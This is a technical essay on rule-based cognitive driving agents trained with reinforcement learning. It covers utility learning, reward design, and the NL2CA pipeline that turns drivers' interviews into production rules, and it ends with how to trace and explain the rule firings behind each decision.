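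To repair this, the engineer has to add a third rule and also add "the right lane is empty" to the conditions of rule A. The third rule is: IF there is a slow vehicle ahead and a car in the right lane, THEN stay and follow. Its action always matches what people do, so its utility approaches 10. But without the added condition, rule A still matches when there is a car on the right, and its utility is now about 8.2 because the program mostly uses it in scenes where overtaking is correct. The first equation then gives a probability of about 0.22 that the driver applies rule A and pulls out into the conflict.

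A rule can also gain utility from situations where no other rule matches. Rule C requires only a slow vehicle ahead, so it also matches when the middle lane is full. Suppose the middle lane is full in 80% of the scenes, and people always overtake in the remaining 20%. In the full-lane scenes, rule C is the only match and earns the reward every time. These successes keep its utility at about 9.2, close to rule A's 10. The driver therefore follows in about 36% of cases when the middle lane is clear, although no person in the recordings did. PPO compares each reward with the usual reward for that state, which is meant to remove this kind of distortion.

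Rahmani and colleagues are more hopeful about combining rules with reinforcement learning. They discuss SOAR-ACPPO, which joins rule-based cognitive control to deep reinforcement learning for lane changes. They argue that such hybrids address the problem of writing rules by hand for complex continuous control, while keeping an interpretability that pure reinforcement learning lacks. A driver that learns only utilities shares just the interpretability, because training never changes its rules, so they stay readable but someone still has to write them.

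Rahmani and colleagues also say that cognitive architectures behave in a principled way in situations for which there is no training data. This is partly true, because rule C applies to a slow tractor as well as a slow car if its condition covers both, and it has the same utility in each case. But that utility was learned from the situations in training. If nearly all of them had a busy middle lane, the driver will be too reluctant to overtake on an empty road, and this won't be visible in its rules.

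### Why a bad rule looks like an untried one

A rule earns a reward of 0 when it disagrees with the person, and new rules start with a utility of 0. Suppose rule A fires once and disagrees. Its share is 0 − 0.01 × 0.5 = −0.005, and its utility falls from 0 to −0.001. After a thousand such failures, its utility would be about −0.005, almost the same as that of a rule that has never fired.

A rule with a long record of failure and a newly added rule can both have utilities near 0. This does little harm when the conflict set also contains a good rule, because the good rule's utility rises above both. In an unusual situation, however, those two may be the only rules that match, and the program will then choose between them more or less at random. A reader who sees the two utilities can't tell which rule has failed and which is new unless the program also stores how often each rule has fired,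 which would take little memory.

A penalty below zero would separate a rule that always failed from one that had never been tried. With −10 for a disagreement, the failed rule's value would fall towards −10, while the untried rule's would stay at 0. The penalty would also make the driver more decisive. It would choose a rule at −10 over a rule at 10 about once in 1.4 million choices, far less often than it chooses a rule at 0 over a rule at 10.

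### Once in 1,200 choices

The first equation gives every matching rule some chance of being chosen. If one rule has a utility of 10 and another has a utility of 0, the odds in favor of the first are exp(10 / 1.41) to 1, or about 1,180 to 1. The program therefore picks the worse rule about once in 1,200 choices, and will keep doing so however long it trains, because a utility can't rise above 10.

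Whether this is rare depends on how often the driver chooses. At one choice a second, the driver makes 1,200 choices in twenty minutes. Other bad rules add to the risk. With ten matching bad rules at 0 beside the good one, the driver would pick one of the ten about once in 120 choices, or every two minutes.

This randomness is useful during training. If the program always picked the rule with the highest utility, one early reward for rule C would stop it from ever trying rule A again. The randomness also accounts for people not always doing the same thing in the same situation. It is hard to justify in a finished car, and an engineer could lower σ after training. At a σ of 0.5, a rule with a utility of 10 loses to one with a utility of 0 about once in 500 million choices. The car would then behave more predictably, but its choices would have even less of the variety found among people. It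 would still follow the wrong rule whenever that rule had the higher utility.

The randomness also limits what the rules can explain. If the car pulls out on the one occasion in 1,200, an engineer can see from rule A's conditions why it was available, but it was selected because of a random draw. To reproduce the incident, the engineer must know the utilities at that moment and the result of the draw.

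### Reinforcement learning or imitation

The reward in these equations is unusual for reinforcement learning because it depends on whether the model predicts what a person did, regardless of what happens to the car. Deng and colleagues recorded people driving through each scene in virtual reality, and the program compared the model's predicted action with the person's. Rule A earns 10 if the person pulled out, even if that led to a crash, and 0 if the person stayed.

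The method is most accurately described as imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour, carried out with a reinforcement-learning update. Because the recording already shows what the person did, the program could credit rule C and mark down rule A as soon as it saw that the person followed, without waiting for either rule to fire. An engineer could even get comparable utilities without trial and error, by counting how often people did what each rule recommends when its conditions matched.

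In a driver trained this way, a utility of 9 for rule A shows that people usually pulled out when the program picked that rule, not that pulling out was safe. The people in the recordings succeeded in only about 86% of trials in the lane-change scene. If the failed drives stay in the training data, a rule that copies the fatal choice earns the full 10 points.

Copying human drivers does have advantages. A model that copies them is unlikely to sit through green lights, as some of the retrained Roach drivers did. Nobody has to set a penalty for collisions or let a learner crash thousands of times. If the purpose is to predict how people drive, agreement with human drivers is the right target.

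A policy trained only on recordings of human drivers may have no guidance when its own mistakes put it in situations those drivers never encountered. For instance, if none of them drifted half out of their lane, the recordings don't show how to recover. A rule-based driver is somewhat better placed than a neural one because its rules still apply wherever their conditions match, but they haven't been tested against a reward in those situations, so they may not lead to good actions.

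### Rewarding how the drive turns out

The usual alternative is to reward the driver for the outcomes of its actions. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), which reports the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a real car, uses about the simplest such reward, the distance the car travels before the safety driver intervenes. *Counterfactual Evolutionary Reasoning* treats safe driving as a problem with sparse rewards, where the learner gets no score for most of its actions, and judges the resulting driver by how often it arrives safely. The 2023 framework of Qi and colleagues also based its reward on the outcome of the decision, so Deng and colleagues' switch to human agreement is a substantial change.

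The two kinds of reward can give opposite results from the same rules. Suppose 100 people meet the slow vehicle, 80 pull out, and 10 of those 80 crash. The 20 who follow are all unharmed. If the reward is for agreement, rule A settles around 8 and rule C around 2, and the driver pulls out 99% of the time. If the reward is instead 10 for finishing unharmed and 0 for a crash, rule A settles around 8.75, because 70 of its 80 uses ended well, and rule C settles around 10. The driver then pulls out 29% of the time.

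That is safer than copying the majority, but it is still a poor driver, because pulling out leads to a crash in one case out of eight. The designer could punish crashes more heavily, but the penalty can be too large. Chen and colleagues subtracted 200 for a collision. With that penalty and α at 0.2, a single crash would lower rule A's utility from 8.75 to about −33. Against a rule C at 10, the program would pick rule A less than once in a trillion choices, so rule A would have practically no chance to regain its utility. The car would almost never overtake again where rule C also matches, even on a road where overtaking is safe. An outcome reward for a rule-based driver therefore needs penalties that fit σ and α, and conditions that separate safe overtakes from dangerous ones.

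An outcome reward also requires outcomes to learn from, and for crashes these have to come from a simulator. The utilities therefore depend on how realistically the other cars behave in it. If the simulated car on the right always gives way, rule A will get a higher utility than it would on a real road.

Human judgement can also affect outcome rewards. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, the distance counted ends when the safety driver takes over, so a nervous safety driver and a relaxed one would give different rewards for the same driving. *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* explicitly includes a person who can correct the learner's unreasonable actions in real time during deep reinforcement learning. The learner can copy these corrections, which cover situations it got itself into and that recordings of good driving leave out. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses recorded driving to estimate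 what reward the person seems to be pursuing, then trains a policy to maximize it.

The choice of reward also affects how human the driver remains. Rahmani and colleagues value cognitive architectures partly because they predict the specific errors that come from overload, inattention and confused memories. Rewarding outcomes tends to remove such errors, which is desirable in a car but defeats the purpose of modelling a person. Rewarding agreement with human choices preserves both good and bad ones, but only those that the rules can express. The driver of Deng and colleagues receives an exact description of the scene, so it can disregard the car on the right only if a rule makes it do so, whereas a distracted person might not notice the car at all.

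## Where the driving rules come from and how the resulting drivers perform

Reinforcement learning can only choose among existing rules, so a cognitive driver depends heavily on where its rules come from. Experts can write them, an algorithm can extract them from recorded driving, or researchers can ask drivers what they did and turn the answers into rules.

Salvucci wrote the rules of his highway driver himself. An expert can include conditions that no recording contains, such as a car coming the wrong way, and can take others straight from the traffic code. But writing rules by hand is laborious, because a new kind of scene usually needs new rules.

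An algorithm can search recordings of people driving for conditions that predict their actions. For the lane-change scene, it might find that people pull out when the slow vehicle is less than 30 metres ahead and the middle lane is clear. Researchers have mined rules for a Soar driver from driving data. This approach can pick up habits that no driver would think to mention, but it can also produce rules based on coincidences rather than drivers' reasons. It also can't find that people check the right lane if that lane was empty in every recording.

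Drivers may mention things in interviews that recordings don't show, such as checking the right lane. Deng and colleagues built NL2CA ("natural language to cognitive agent") to turn such interviews into rules automatically, using large language models, which are neural networks trained to generate text. They say that almost all earlier researchers who generated rules with language models had asked the model directly how an agent should act in an unknown situation. They expected rules based on people's accounts to match human behaviour better.

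### How a sentence becomes a rule

NL2CA first translates each passage of an interview into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what holds over time. An LTL formula combines simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the middle lane is clear", using "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually", and another operator refers to the next moment. The formula "a U b" ("a until b") means that b becomes true at some point and a stays true until then.

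Suppose a driver says: "There was a slow car in front and the middle lane was free, so I moved over." (This sentence and the translation error below are illustrations.)

1. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which Deng and colleagues had trained further on sentences paired with formulas, writes a first version: G(slow vehicle ahead → change lane). It has left out the middle lane.
2. Two critic models compare the formula with the sentence. Each is either DeepSeek R1 or DeepSeek V3, picked at random. If a critic reports the missing condition, another copy of R1, called the revisor, writes a corrected formula: G((slow vehicle ahead ∧ middle lane clear) → change lane). Each objection produces its own corrected version, so the formulas form a tree. The process stops when the critics approve a version or the tree reaches its maximum depth, which was 2 here.
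3. Another language model replaces the phrases with variables that the driving program can compute. It tries to write one rule for steering and one for speed. The sentence contains nothing about speed, so for that rule the model should answer "pass".
4. The program runs the new rule in pyactr, a Python library for cognitive models. If the rule fails to run, the error message goes back to the language model for another attempt. The program also compares the rule with existing ones and discards duplicates.

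The result is rule A: IF there is a slow vehicle ahead and the middle lane is clear, THEN change lane.

When a tree reaches its limit without the critics approving a formula, the algorithm published by Deng and colleagues returns the formula at the tree's root. This is the revisor's earliest version, so any later corrections are lost.

### The sentence that needs "until"

Now suppose another driver says: "I stayed behind the slow car until the one on the right had gone past." A natural translation is

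G(slow vehicle ahead → (follow U right car has passed))

NL2CA marks this as an "inference error" and makes no rule from it. It makes rules only from formulas of the form G(a → b), where a and b contain no time operators. Deng and colleagues reason that an IF-THEN rule has no equivalent of "until" or "eventually", and that text that needs them is too complex to convert.

This is a costly filter for the lane-change scene. Waiting for another car is a sensible response there, and "until" is how people usually describe waiting. In this case the loss is also avoidable, because the following formula has the permitted form:

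G((slow vehicle ahead ∧ ¬ right car has passed) → follow)

A driver that rechecks this rule every cycle will keep following until the car on the right has gone. The version with "until" differs slightly because it also requires that the car eventually pass, but a driver can wait without that guarantee. NL2CA's critics can check a formula against a desired format, so a critic might be able to trigger this rewriting.

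Sentences can also fail because of their vocabulary. The variables come from a list prepared in advance, and a rule containing an undefined variable also counts as an inference error. If the list has no variable for the car on the right, for example, no interview can get that car into the rules. Deng and colleagues call the method "fully automated without any human intervention", which is fair for the translation, but people still decide which variables the rules can use.

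The conversion also changes what the driver said. "I moved over" describes one decision on one drive, but the G ("always") in the formula makes it a rule for every occasion. Rules A and C contradict each other as LTL formulas whenever both match, because a car can't change lane and stay at the same moment, but as production rules they only compete in the conflict set. A single rule set can therefore draw on interviews with drivers who disagree, but a formula that begins with "always" doesn't guarantee that the car will always do what it describes.

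### How accurate the translation is

Deng and colleagues tested the translation step on two public benchmarks. On the harder one, the full procedure got 80.6% of the sentences right, judged by hand. The fine-tuned Qwen model alone got 22.2%, and DeepSeek R1 alone got 63.9%. R1 still scored 63.9% after revising its own answers, so separate critics seem to help. The percentages are consistent with a set of 36 sentences, which would mean the full procedure got 29 right and R1 got 23.

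The results with the critics were worse on the larger benchmark. Qwen, which had trained on examples from the same dataset, scored 97.5% on its own, while the full procedure scored 90.2% on a random sample of 143 sentences. The critics may therefore have introduced errors into some formulas that were already correct. GPT-4, with a person helping to correct it, scored 94.4% on the harder benchmark but only 78.3% on the larger one.

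Neither benchmark consists of driving interviews, so the error rate on driving interviews could be higher or lower. Deng and colleagues report that most of the rules generated from their interviews were "viable", meaning that they could run, weren't duplicates and contained no undefined variables or operators. A viable rule could still differ from what the driver said. In the example above, the first version, which left out the middle lane, would have counted as viable.

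### Three scenes and 34 drivers

The driving experiment used three scenes in CARLA, which were a lane change, a highway and an intersection. In the highway scene, a group of vehicles ahead occupies all three lanes, and a car on the right tries to cut in. In the intersection scene, the driver has to turn right at traffic lights while a pedestrian tries to cross the road.

Deng and colleagues recruited 34 people to drive in virtual reality. Each person drove each scene about twice, for a total of about 70 drives per scene. The researchers told them to reach the destination, obey the traffic rules and avoid collisions. After recording the drives, the researchers interviewed each person about what they decided and why. The driving rules came from these interviews, and the reward depended on the human choices in the recordings.

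Two drivers are based on the interviews. For the literal driver, the language model translated only what people had said. For the filled-in driver, it also inferred conditions that people might have left out. The table compares their success rates, in percent, with those of the hand-written driver of Li, Qi and colleagues.

| | People | Hand-written rules | Literal interview rules | Filled-in interview rules |
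|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 53.73 | 25.00 | 58.70 | 12.00 |
| Intersection | 84.13 | 75.00 | 85.71 | 76.60 |
| Lane change | 85.92 | 95.92 | 91.30 | 63.82 |

The literal driver averaged 78.57%, against 65.30% for the hand-written one, but most of that lead comes from the highway. With about 50 test runs for each driver, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points, which is enough to explain the difference between the two at the intersection and the hand-written driver's lead in the lane-change scene. The 34-point gap on the highway is too large for chance to explain. The literal driver's lead over people is within the range of chance in all three scenes.

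Deng and colleagues describe their results as averages over 50 runs, but the literal driver's 58.70% success rate on the highway can't be a share of 50. It would fit 27 successes in 46 runs, and the driver's 91.30% success rate in the lane-change scene would fit 42 in 46. In the lane-change scene, its average completion rate was 89.73%, which is lower than its success rate. If completion means the share of the route covered, and a successful drive covers all of it, the two figures can't come from the same runs. The success rates may leave out some runs. If those runs were failures, the literal driver's success rates would drop to 54% on the highway and 84% in the lane-change scene.

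### Complete reasoning and failed drives

Deng and colleagues also report a reasoning success rate, in percent, which they link to how complete a driver's reasoning is. It appears to measure how often the rules lead to any action.

| | Hand-written rules | Literal interview rules | Filled-in interview rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 98.67 | 87.62 | 93.07 |
| Intersection | 100.00 | 99.46 | 99.62 |
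| Lane change | 99.73 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On the highway, the hand-written rules almost always produced a decision, but the car failed in three-quarters of its runs. The literal driver's reasoning failed about one time in eight, but it succeeded more than twice as often as the driver with hand-written rules. In the lane-change scene, the filled-in driver had a perfect reasoning score but failed in over a third of its runs. So a reasoning path that reaches a conclusion is very weak evidence that the conclusion is safe.

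The filled-in driver's rules include conditions that a language model added to people's explanations. If someone says "I moved over because the car in front was slow", the model could reasonably add that the middle lane was clear and that nothing was coming up fast from behind. Each added condition makes the rule match less often. Deng and colleagues suggest that this left the driver with too few options to reproduce the variety in people's choices.

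Running out of rules can't fully explain its failures, because on the highway its rules reached a decision more often than the literal driver's did. Perhaps the extra conditions kept good rules out of the conflict set and left worse ones to fire.

### What the comparison leaves out

The model drivers received exact scene descriptions instead of camera images, so the experiment does not estimate how often perception errors would cause crashes in runs that otherwise succeeded.

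The results table contains no neural driver either. Deng and colleagues mention that the approach of Li, Qi and colleagues reportedly beat a standard PPO driver in a separate, earlier test. Without a neural driver in the same three scenes, the results don't show whether readable rules worsen performance. They also don't show how the drivers would perform in other scenes, since each driver trained on recordings of the scene where it was tested.

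The human drivers weren't a high standard to copy, since they failed in 46% of highway drives (consistent with 31 failures in 67). Deng and colleagues designed the scenes as difficult corner cases, and driving in virtual reality may have made them harder. Still, an automated driver that matched these people perfectly would be unfit for any road where such scenes are common.

A similar success rate doesn't mean similar driving. At the intersection, the literal driver and the people succeeded about equally often, but the driver's runs took 7.25 seconds on average and the people's took 16.08. To compare the choices themselves, Deng and colleagues took the ten situations with the most recorded human decisions and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

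JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P is the model's probability for each action, Q is the people's, and M is the average of the two. KL(P, M) is the sum of P × ln(P / M) over all actions. If 70% of people follow the slow vehicle and the model follows with a probability of 0.94, the divergence is about 0.05, out of a maximum of 0.69.

The literal driver had the lowest average divergence of the three models, so its choices were the most human-like. But the ten most common situations may include few of the moments just before a crash, which matter most for safety.

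### Whether drivers know their own reasons

NL2CA treats drivers' explanations of why they acted as accurate. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such explanations are often wrong because people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On their account, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, and this can feel just like remembering.

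In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

Another experiment they report, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to the problem of driving rules because it compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. They rated her and then estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her.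 Other people, who had only heard a short description of each detail, made nearly the same estimates.

Nisbett and Wilson use a driving example, "I came to a stop because the light started to change," to illustrate explanations that follow from an explicit social rule. Such an explanation will usually be right, but anyone who knows the rule could give it without driving. If most of what drivers say in interviews is like this, the interviews add little to what an expert would write. Deng and colleagues could test this by asking people who had only read a description of each scene to explain what a driver would do, then building a reinforcement-learning driver from those answers. If it performed as well as the literal driver, the interview reports would depend little on what drivers remembered.

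Nisbett and Wilson were open about the weaknesses of their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people might report more accurately if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

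### When reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's reliability depends on how researchers obtain it. In their account, people can report information they were attending to while it is still in short-term memory. They have to infer an answer if the question comes too late or concerns information they never attended to.

Ericsson and Simon cite experiments with much better results than the stocking study. In one, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. They argue that many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review asked questions that memory couldn't answer. For instance, a person can't remember why they behaved differently from someone in another experimental group, because they never made that comparison.

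NL2CA's interviews meet these conditions only in part. Drivers were asked about drives they had just made, which is better than asking how they drive in general. But they were interviewed after driving and asked for reasons, which Ericsson and Simon warn may not be available at all for many activities. They also found that people report less about processes that have become automatic through practice. Steering and routine braking are obvious examples. A driver may remember noticing the car on the right and deciding to wait, but probably not what first made them lift their foot from the accelerator.

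Asking people to talk while they drive would shorten the delay. Ericsson and Simon mention experiments with commentary driving, in which people name every hazard they see. They point out that this adds a task, because drivers must keep judging whether what they notice is a hazard. People also tend to fall silent under heavy mental load, so they would probably say the least when the two cars start moving towards the same lane.

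The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both give reasons to distrust an explanation of sudden braking and both allow that people can describe some of their choices accurately. More recent evidence supports the view that people can accurately describe choices they make without hurry. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies on choices between homes or films. Participants made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights calculated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Unlike the participants in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, they were also more accurate than observers, even though the observers had seen all their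 choices.

People were less accurate about the procedure they had followed, such as basing the whole choice on one attribute. Morris and colleagues found that people who used a given shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who didn't. This is a problem for rules taken from interviews, because a production rule describes a procedure. A driver may correctly say that the gap and the car on the right both mattered, but be wrong about how the two combined in the decision.

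Language models may be quite good at identifying the reasons people state. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used one to find reasons in people's written accounts of choosing between lotteries. These reasons were consistent with the person's choice in 95% of trials. This is good evidence that the model identified the stated reasons correctly, but weaker evidence that those reasons caused the choices, because people who make up a reason afterwards usually make up one that fits.

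Omissions are a separate problem. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a verbal record is relatively reliable for what it contains, but not for what it leaves out. If someone checks the right lane but forgets to mention it, the literal driver's rule has no condition about that lane and applies whether or not a car is there.

### Whether training repairs a false report

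Deng and colleagues expect cognitive reinforcement learning to handle faulty rules because it compares them with what people did. This works when a driver's report contradicts the recorded behaviour. If a driver claims to overtake whenever the middle lane is clear, but the recordings show people following the car ahead, the rule earns little reward and its utility stays low.

A rule based on a false reason can still earn a high utility if it predicts the right action. Suppose a driver says they stayed back because the car on the right was signalling, when in fact they had reacted to its sideways movement. The interview produces the rule: IF there is a slow vehicle ahead and the car on the right is signalling, THEN follow. If the car on the right always signals as it moves over in the simulation, this rule matches what people do every time, and its utility approaches 10. On a road where that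 car moves over without signalling, the rule no longer applies but Rule A still does, so the simulated driver may pull out.

A few exceptions in the recordings would hardly weaken the false rule. If the car on the right signalled but stayed in its lane in one drive out of twenty, and people overtook in that drive, the rule would still be right in the other nineteen, so its utility would settle around 9.5.

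If a second driver correctly mentions the sideways movement, the program has two rules for following, one based on the signal and one on the movement. When both match, both earn the reward, so the program ends up picking each about half the time. The car follows either way, but the reasoning path shows the signal as the reason on some drives and the movement on others. Each path accurately records the rule that fired, but only the movement is the reason people had for waiting.

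Training also can't restore a reason that nobody mentioned, because it changes only the utilities.

To expose a false reason, researchers need recordings in which the possible reasons occur separately. They could have people drive one version of the scene where the car on the right signals but stays in its lane, and another where it moves without signalling. The rule about signalling would lose reward if people overtook in the first version, and the rule about movement would gain reward if they waited in the second. Nisbett and Bellows used the same approach when they varied the five details of the job application independently. Testing each reason this way requires more human drives, which offsets some of the labour that automatic rule-writing was meant to save.

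## What a reasoning path contains and how it is extracted

A reasoning path is the ordered record of the conditions matched and the rules fired that led to one action. A rule firing belongs to the path if it issued the action, or if it produced something that a later firing on the path needed to match. Deng and colleagues use the term without defining it when they describe how each reward is shared among the rules on the path. Their driver chooses steering and speed separately, so staying in lane and slowing down would each have their own path.

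A raw log is longer than a path because it includes firings that had no effect on the action. The full causal history of the drive would be longer still, because it would cover why the car was in the left lane, how the perception software detected the slow vehicle, and how training set the utilities. A path begins where information enters the buffers, so it repeats any error the perception software made.

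A justification given to a passenger doesn't have to come from the log. "I'm staying back because it's safer" may reassure the passenger, but neither rule A nor rule C has a condition about safety.

### Recording each cycle

To extract a path, an engineer first needs a log of every cycle, with the contents of the buffers, the conflict set, the utility of each rule in it, and the rule that fired. The software that runs the model has to keep this log because the simulated driver can't. Laird points out that ACT-R doesn't report the status of rule selection in any buffer, so the driver's rules can't access which other rules matched.

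The log must also include the values that each rule matched. Rules often contain variables, such as "any vehicle in the middle lane", and ACT-R fills these in from the buffers when the rule matches, as *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes. Without the values, the log would show that a rule about a vehicle fired, but not which vehicle.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. An ACT-R driver runs about 20 cycles a second, so at a kilobyte per cycle, an hour of driving would need about 72 megabytes.

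Soar already keeps much of this record. According to the manual chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the program stores what each firing matched and created, with links to the earlier firings that created the matched items. Chunking follows these links backwards to find which conditions a result depended on. An engineer can browse the same links with Soar's *explain* command. Its manual page shows an example in which five rule firings lead to an order to move a robot gripper above a block. Next to each condition is the firing that created the matched item, or a note that the item came from a higher-level problem.

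### Tracing back from the action

Suppose the log for the lane-change scene contains the six cycles below. They are an illustration in the style of ACT-R.

| Cycle | Rule that fired | What it matched | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check middle lane | Goal: keep driving | A glance that shows the middle lane is clear |
| 2 | Read speedometer | Goal: keep driving | Own speed: 7 m/s |
| 3 | Look ahead | Goal: keep driving | Vehicle ahead: 3 m/s |
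| 4 | Mark as slow | Vehicle ahead: 3 m/s (limit 5) | Slow vehicle ahead |
| 5 | Recall middle lane | Slow vehicle ahead | Memory of the glance: middle lane clear |
| 6 | Rule C | Slow vehicle ahead | Stay and follow |

The trace starts from the action, "stay and follow", which rule C issued in cycle 6. Rule C's only condition matched "slow vehicle ahead", which came from cycle 4. The rule in cycle 4 needed the vehicle's speed, which came from cycle 3. The rule in cycle 3 needed only the goal of driving, which was present from the start, so the trace ends there.

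This leaves cycles 3, 4 and 6. The speedometer reading drops out because no later rule on the path used it. The glance at the middle lane and the memory of it drop out too, because rule C has no condition about that lane.

The reader needs the glance to understand the choice, because Rule A also matched in cycle 6, and only because the driver recalled a clear middle lane. The engineer should therefore trace back from the conditions of every rule in the final conflict set, including those that lost. This restores cycles 1 and 5 and leaves out only the speedometer reading.

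Memory retrieval is the weakest step in this trace. If the driver had glanced at the middle lane twice and seen a car there the first time, which of the two memories was retrieved would depend on their activations. The Soar manual warns of a similar problem with chunking, which has no access to the reasons a memory system returned one item rather than another. To explain the recall, the log would have to include the activations.

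### The lane-change path in words

At this point in training, rule C has a utility of 3.6 and rule A has a utility of 0. The last step is to put the remaining cycles into words:

> The driver glanced at the middle lane and saw no vehicle. It then looked ahead and saw a vehicle moving at 3 m/s, which counts as slow because the limit is 5 m/s. It recalled that the middle lane was clear. Two rules matched: rule C (stay and follow), which requires a slow vehicle ahead, and rule A (change lane), which also requires a clear middle lane. Rule C had a utility of 3.6 and rule A had 0, so the probability of following was 0.93. The random draw selected rule C, and the car stayed in its lane.

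A path that left out the actions the car did not choose would be much shorter: "There was a slow vehicle ahead, so the car followed it." This is true, but a reader would probably conclude that the car always follows slow vehicles, when it would pull out in 7% of identical situations.

The short version would also be the same if the middle lane had been full. Only Rule C would then have matched, so the car would have had no alternative. Here it had one but happened not to take it.

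Omitting rule A also hides the most dangerous feature of this driver, which is that neither rule has a condition about the right lane. A reader who knows that a car on the right was about to move over might think the driver decided to follow because it had noticed that car, when it actually avoided the conflict because of a utility and a random draw.

### Why a rule matched and why the program preferred it

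The path fully explains why rule C matched. There was a vehicle ahead, and its speed of 3 m/s was below the 5 m/s limit for "slow". An engineer can check each fact against a recording of the scene.

The path explains much less about why the program chose rule C over rule A. It shows that 3.6 is greater than 0, but doesn't contain the training history that produced those numbers. Rule C reached 3.6 because the people in the recordings followed twice when it fired, and rule A is at 0 because the program had never tried it.

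A very different history could have produced almost the same path, because a rule that agreed with people in only 360 of 1,000 firings would also have a utility of around 3.6.

To explain the car's preference, the engineer needs a second log, from training, that records the scene, the rule and the reward for every change in a utility. The engineer could then say that the car preferred to follow because people had followed in two particular scenes, and could check whether those scenes resembled the present one, but still wouldn't know why the people had followed.

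Soar's symbolic preferences have conditions that an engineer can trace back like any other match. By default, however, Soar omits preferences when it traces a result back. According to the manual, this is because agent designers traditionally expected preferences to make a search more efficient without affecting whether its result was correct. That assumption is unsafe for rules A and C, since the preference between them can decide whether two cars collide. An engineer can switch on a setting that includes the relevant preferences in the trace.

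Soar can print the calculations and value updates for numeric preferences learned from reward, but both outputs are off by default, according to *trace*, the manual page for Soar's logging command. If nobody turns them on before training, this information may be missing when someone needs to explain an incident.

### "Why not change lane?"

People often ask contrastive questions about why a car did one thing instead of another, such as "Why not change lane?" To answer them, the engineer has to look at the rules that would have produced the alternative.

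In the example, rule A matched but had only a 7% chance of being selected, and the draw selected another rule. Explaining this requires the utilities and the result of the draw. If rule A hadn't matched, the explanation would be the condition that failed, for example because there was a car in the middle lane. The engineer can work this out afterwards from the buffer contents and the list of rules. If someone asks why the car didn't slow down to let the car on the right go first, the list of rules alone shows that the driver has no rule for doing so.

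A good explanation of a decision often includes what would have changed it. For a single cycle, an engineer can find this without running a simulator by editing the recorded state, matching the rules again, and recalculating the probabilities.

| Change to the recorded state | Rules that match | Probability of following |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and C | 0.93 |
| A car is in the middle lane | C | 1 |
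| The vehicle ahead is not slow | Neither | No choice between A and C |
| The right lane is empty | A and C | 0.93 |

The last row shows that the car on the right made no difference, which would be hard to notice if the path left that car out.

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, automated this kind of questioning. His system, Debrief, explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot written in Soar. It stored the situation at each important decision and later put the pilot program back in that situation to see what it would choose. Debrief then removed facts from the situation one at a time. If removing a fact changed the program's choice, Debrief counted that fact as a reason for the original choice and recorded the new action as an alternative.

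In one case, a user asked why the pilot had started using its weapons. Debrief needed seven reruns, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it did. In its answer, Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown towards the other aircraft in slightly different circumstances.

Johnson tried Debrief with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots. He reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, but gives no figures. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson added support for questions about beliefs. For a car, an equivalent question would be "Why did you think the middle lane was clear?", which the engineer can answer by following the trace back to the glance.

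Johnson's method needs some changes for a driver that chooses at random. Before removing any facts, Debrief checks that the program makes its original choice again. The lane-change driver would fail this check 7% of the time even if the engineer had restored its state perfectly, so the check should compare probabilities instead of single choices. When the program runs for several cycles, it can also restore a fact that the engineer removed. For example, if the engineer deletes the memory of the middle lane, the driver may look again. Johnson had to make Debrief detect when the program restored a deleted fact.

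An engineer cannot answer a question about consequences, such as "Would the car have crashed if it had changed lane?", from the driver's log alone. The car on the right moves over only if the first car tries to overtake. In a recorded drive where the first car followed instead, the other car stays in its lane, so replaying that drive would make overtaking look safe. The engineer has to run the scene again in a simulator where the other car reacts realistically.

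### Paths that are easy to misread

Removing one fact at a time doesn't show which facts mattered when either of two rules would have produced the same decision. Suppose a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is on the crossing, and it has a separate braking rule for each. If an engineer removes only the light, the car still brakes for the pedestrian, and if the engineer removes only the pedestrian, it still brakes for the light. Each fact seems irrelevant, although the car would have driven on if both had been removed.

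Testing facts in pairs would reveal this, but ten facts make 45 pairs to test in addition to the ten single removals. Listing every matching rule that recommends braking, including those that did not fire, takes less work. Soar's records can have the same gap, because when several rules create the same type of preference for an operator, Soar includes in the trace only the first one it encounters.

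If the draw had selected rule A, it would be misleading to write only that "the car changed lane because the middle lane was clear". The written path should also give the 7% probability and mention the draw. ACT-R usually adds random noise to each rule's utility and picks the rule with the highest total, so an ACT-R driver's log should include those totals.

Soar's designers were stricter about chance. Chunking doesn't turn reasoning into a rule if the program chose an operator at random, or by numeric preferences or reinforcement learning, because, according to the manual, the same reasoning could lead to a different result next time. By this standard, none of the lane-change driver's choices between rules A and C would be turned into a rule.

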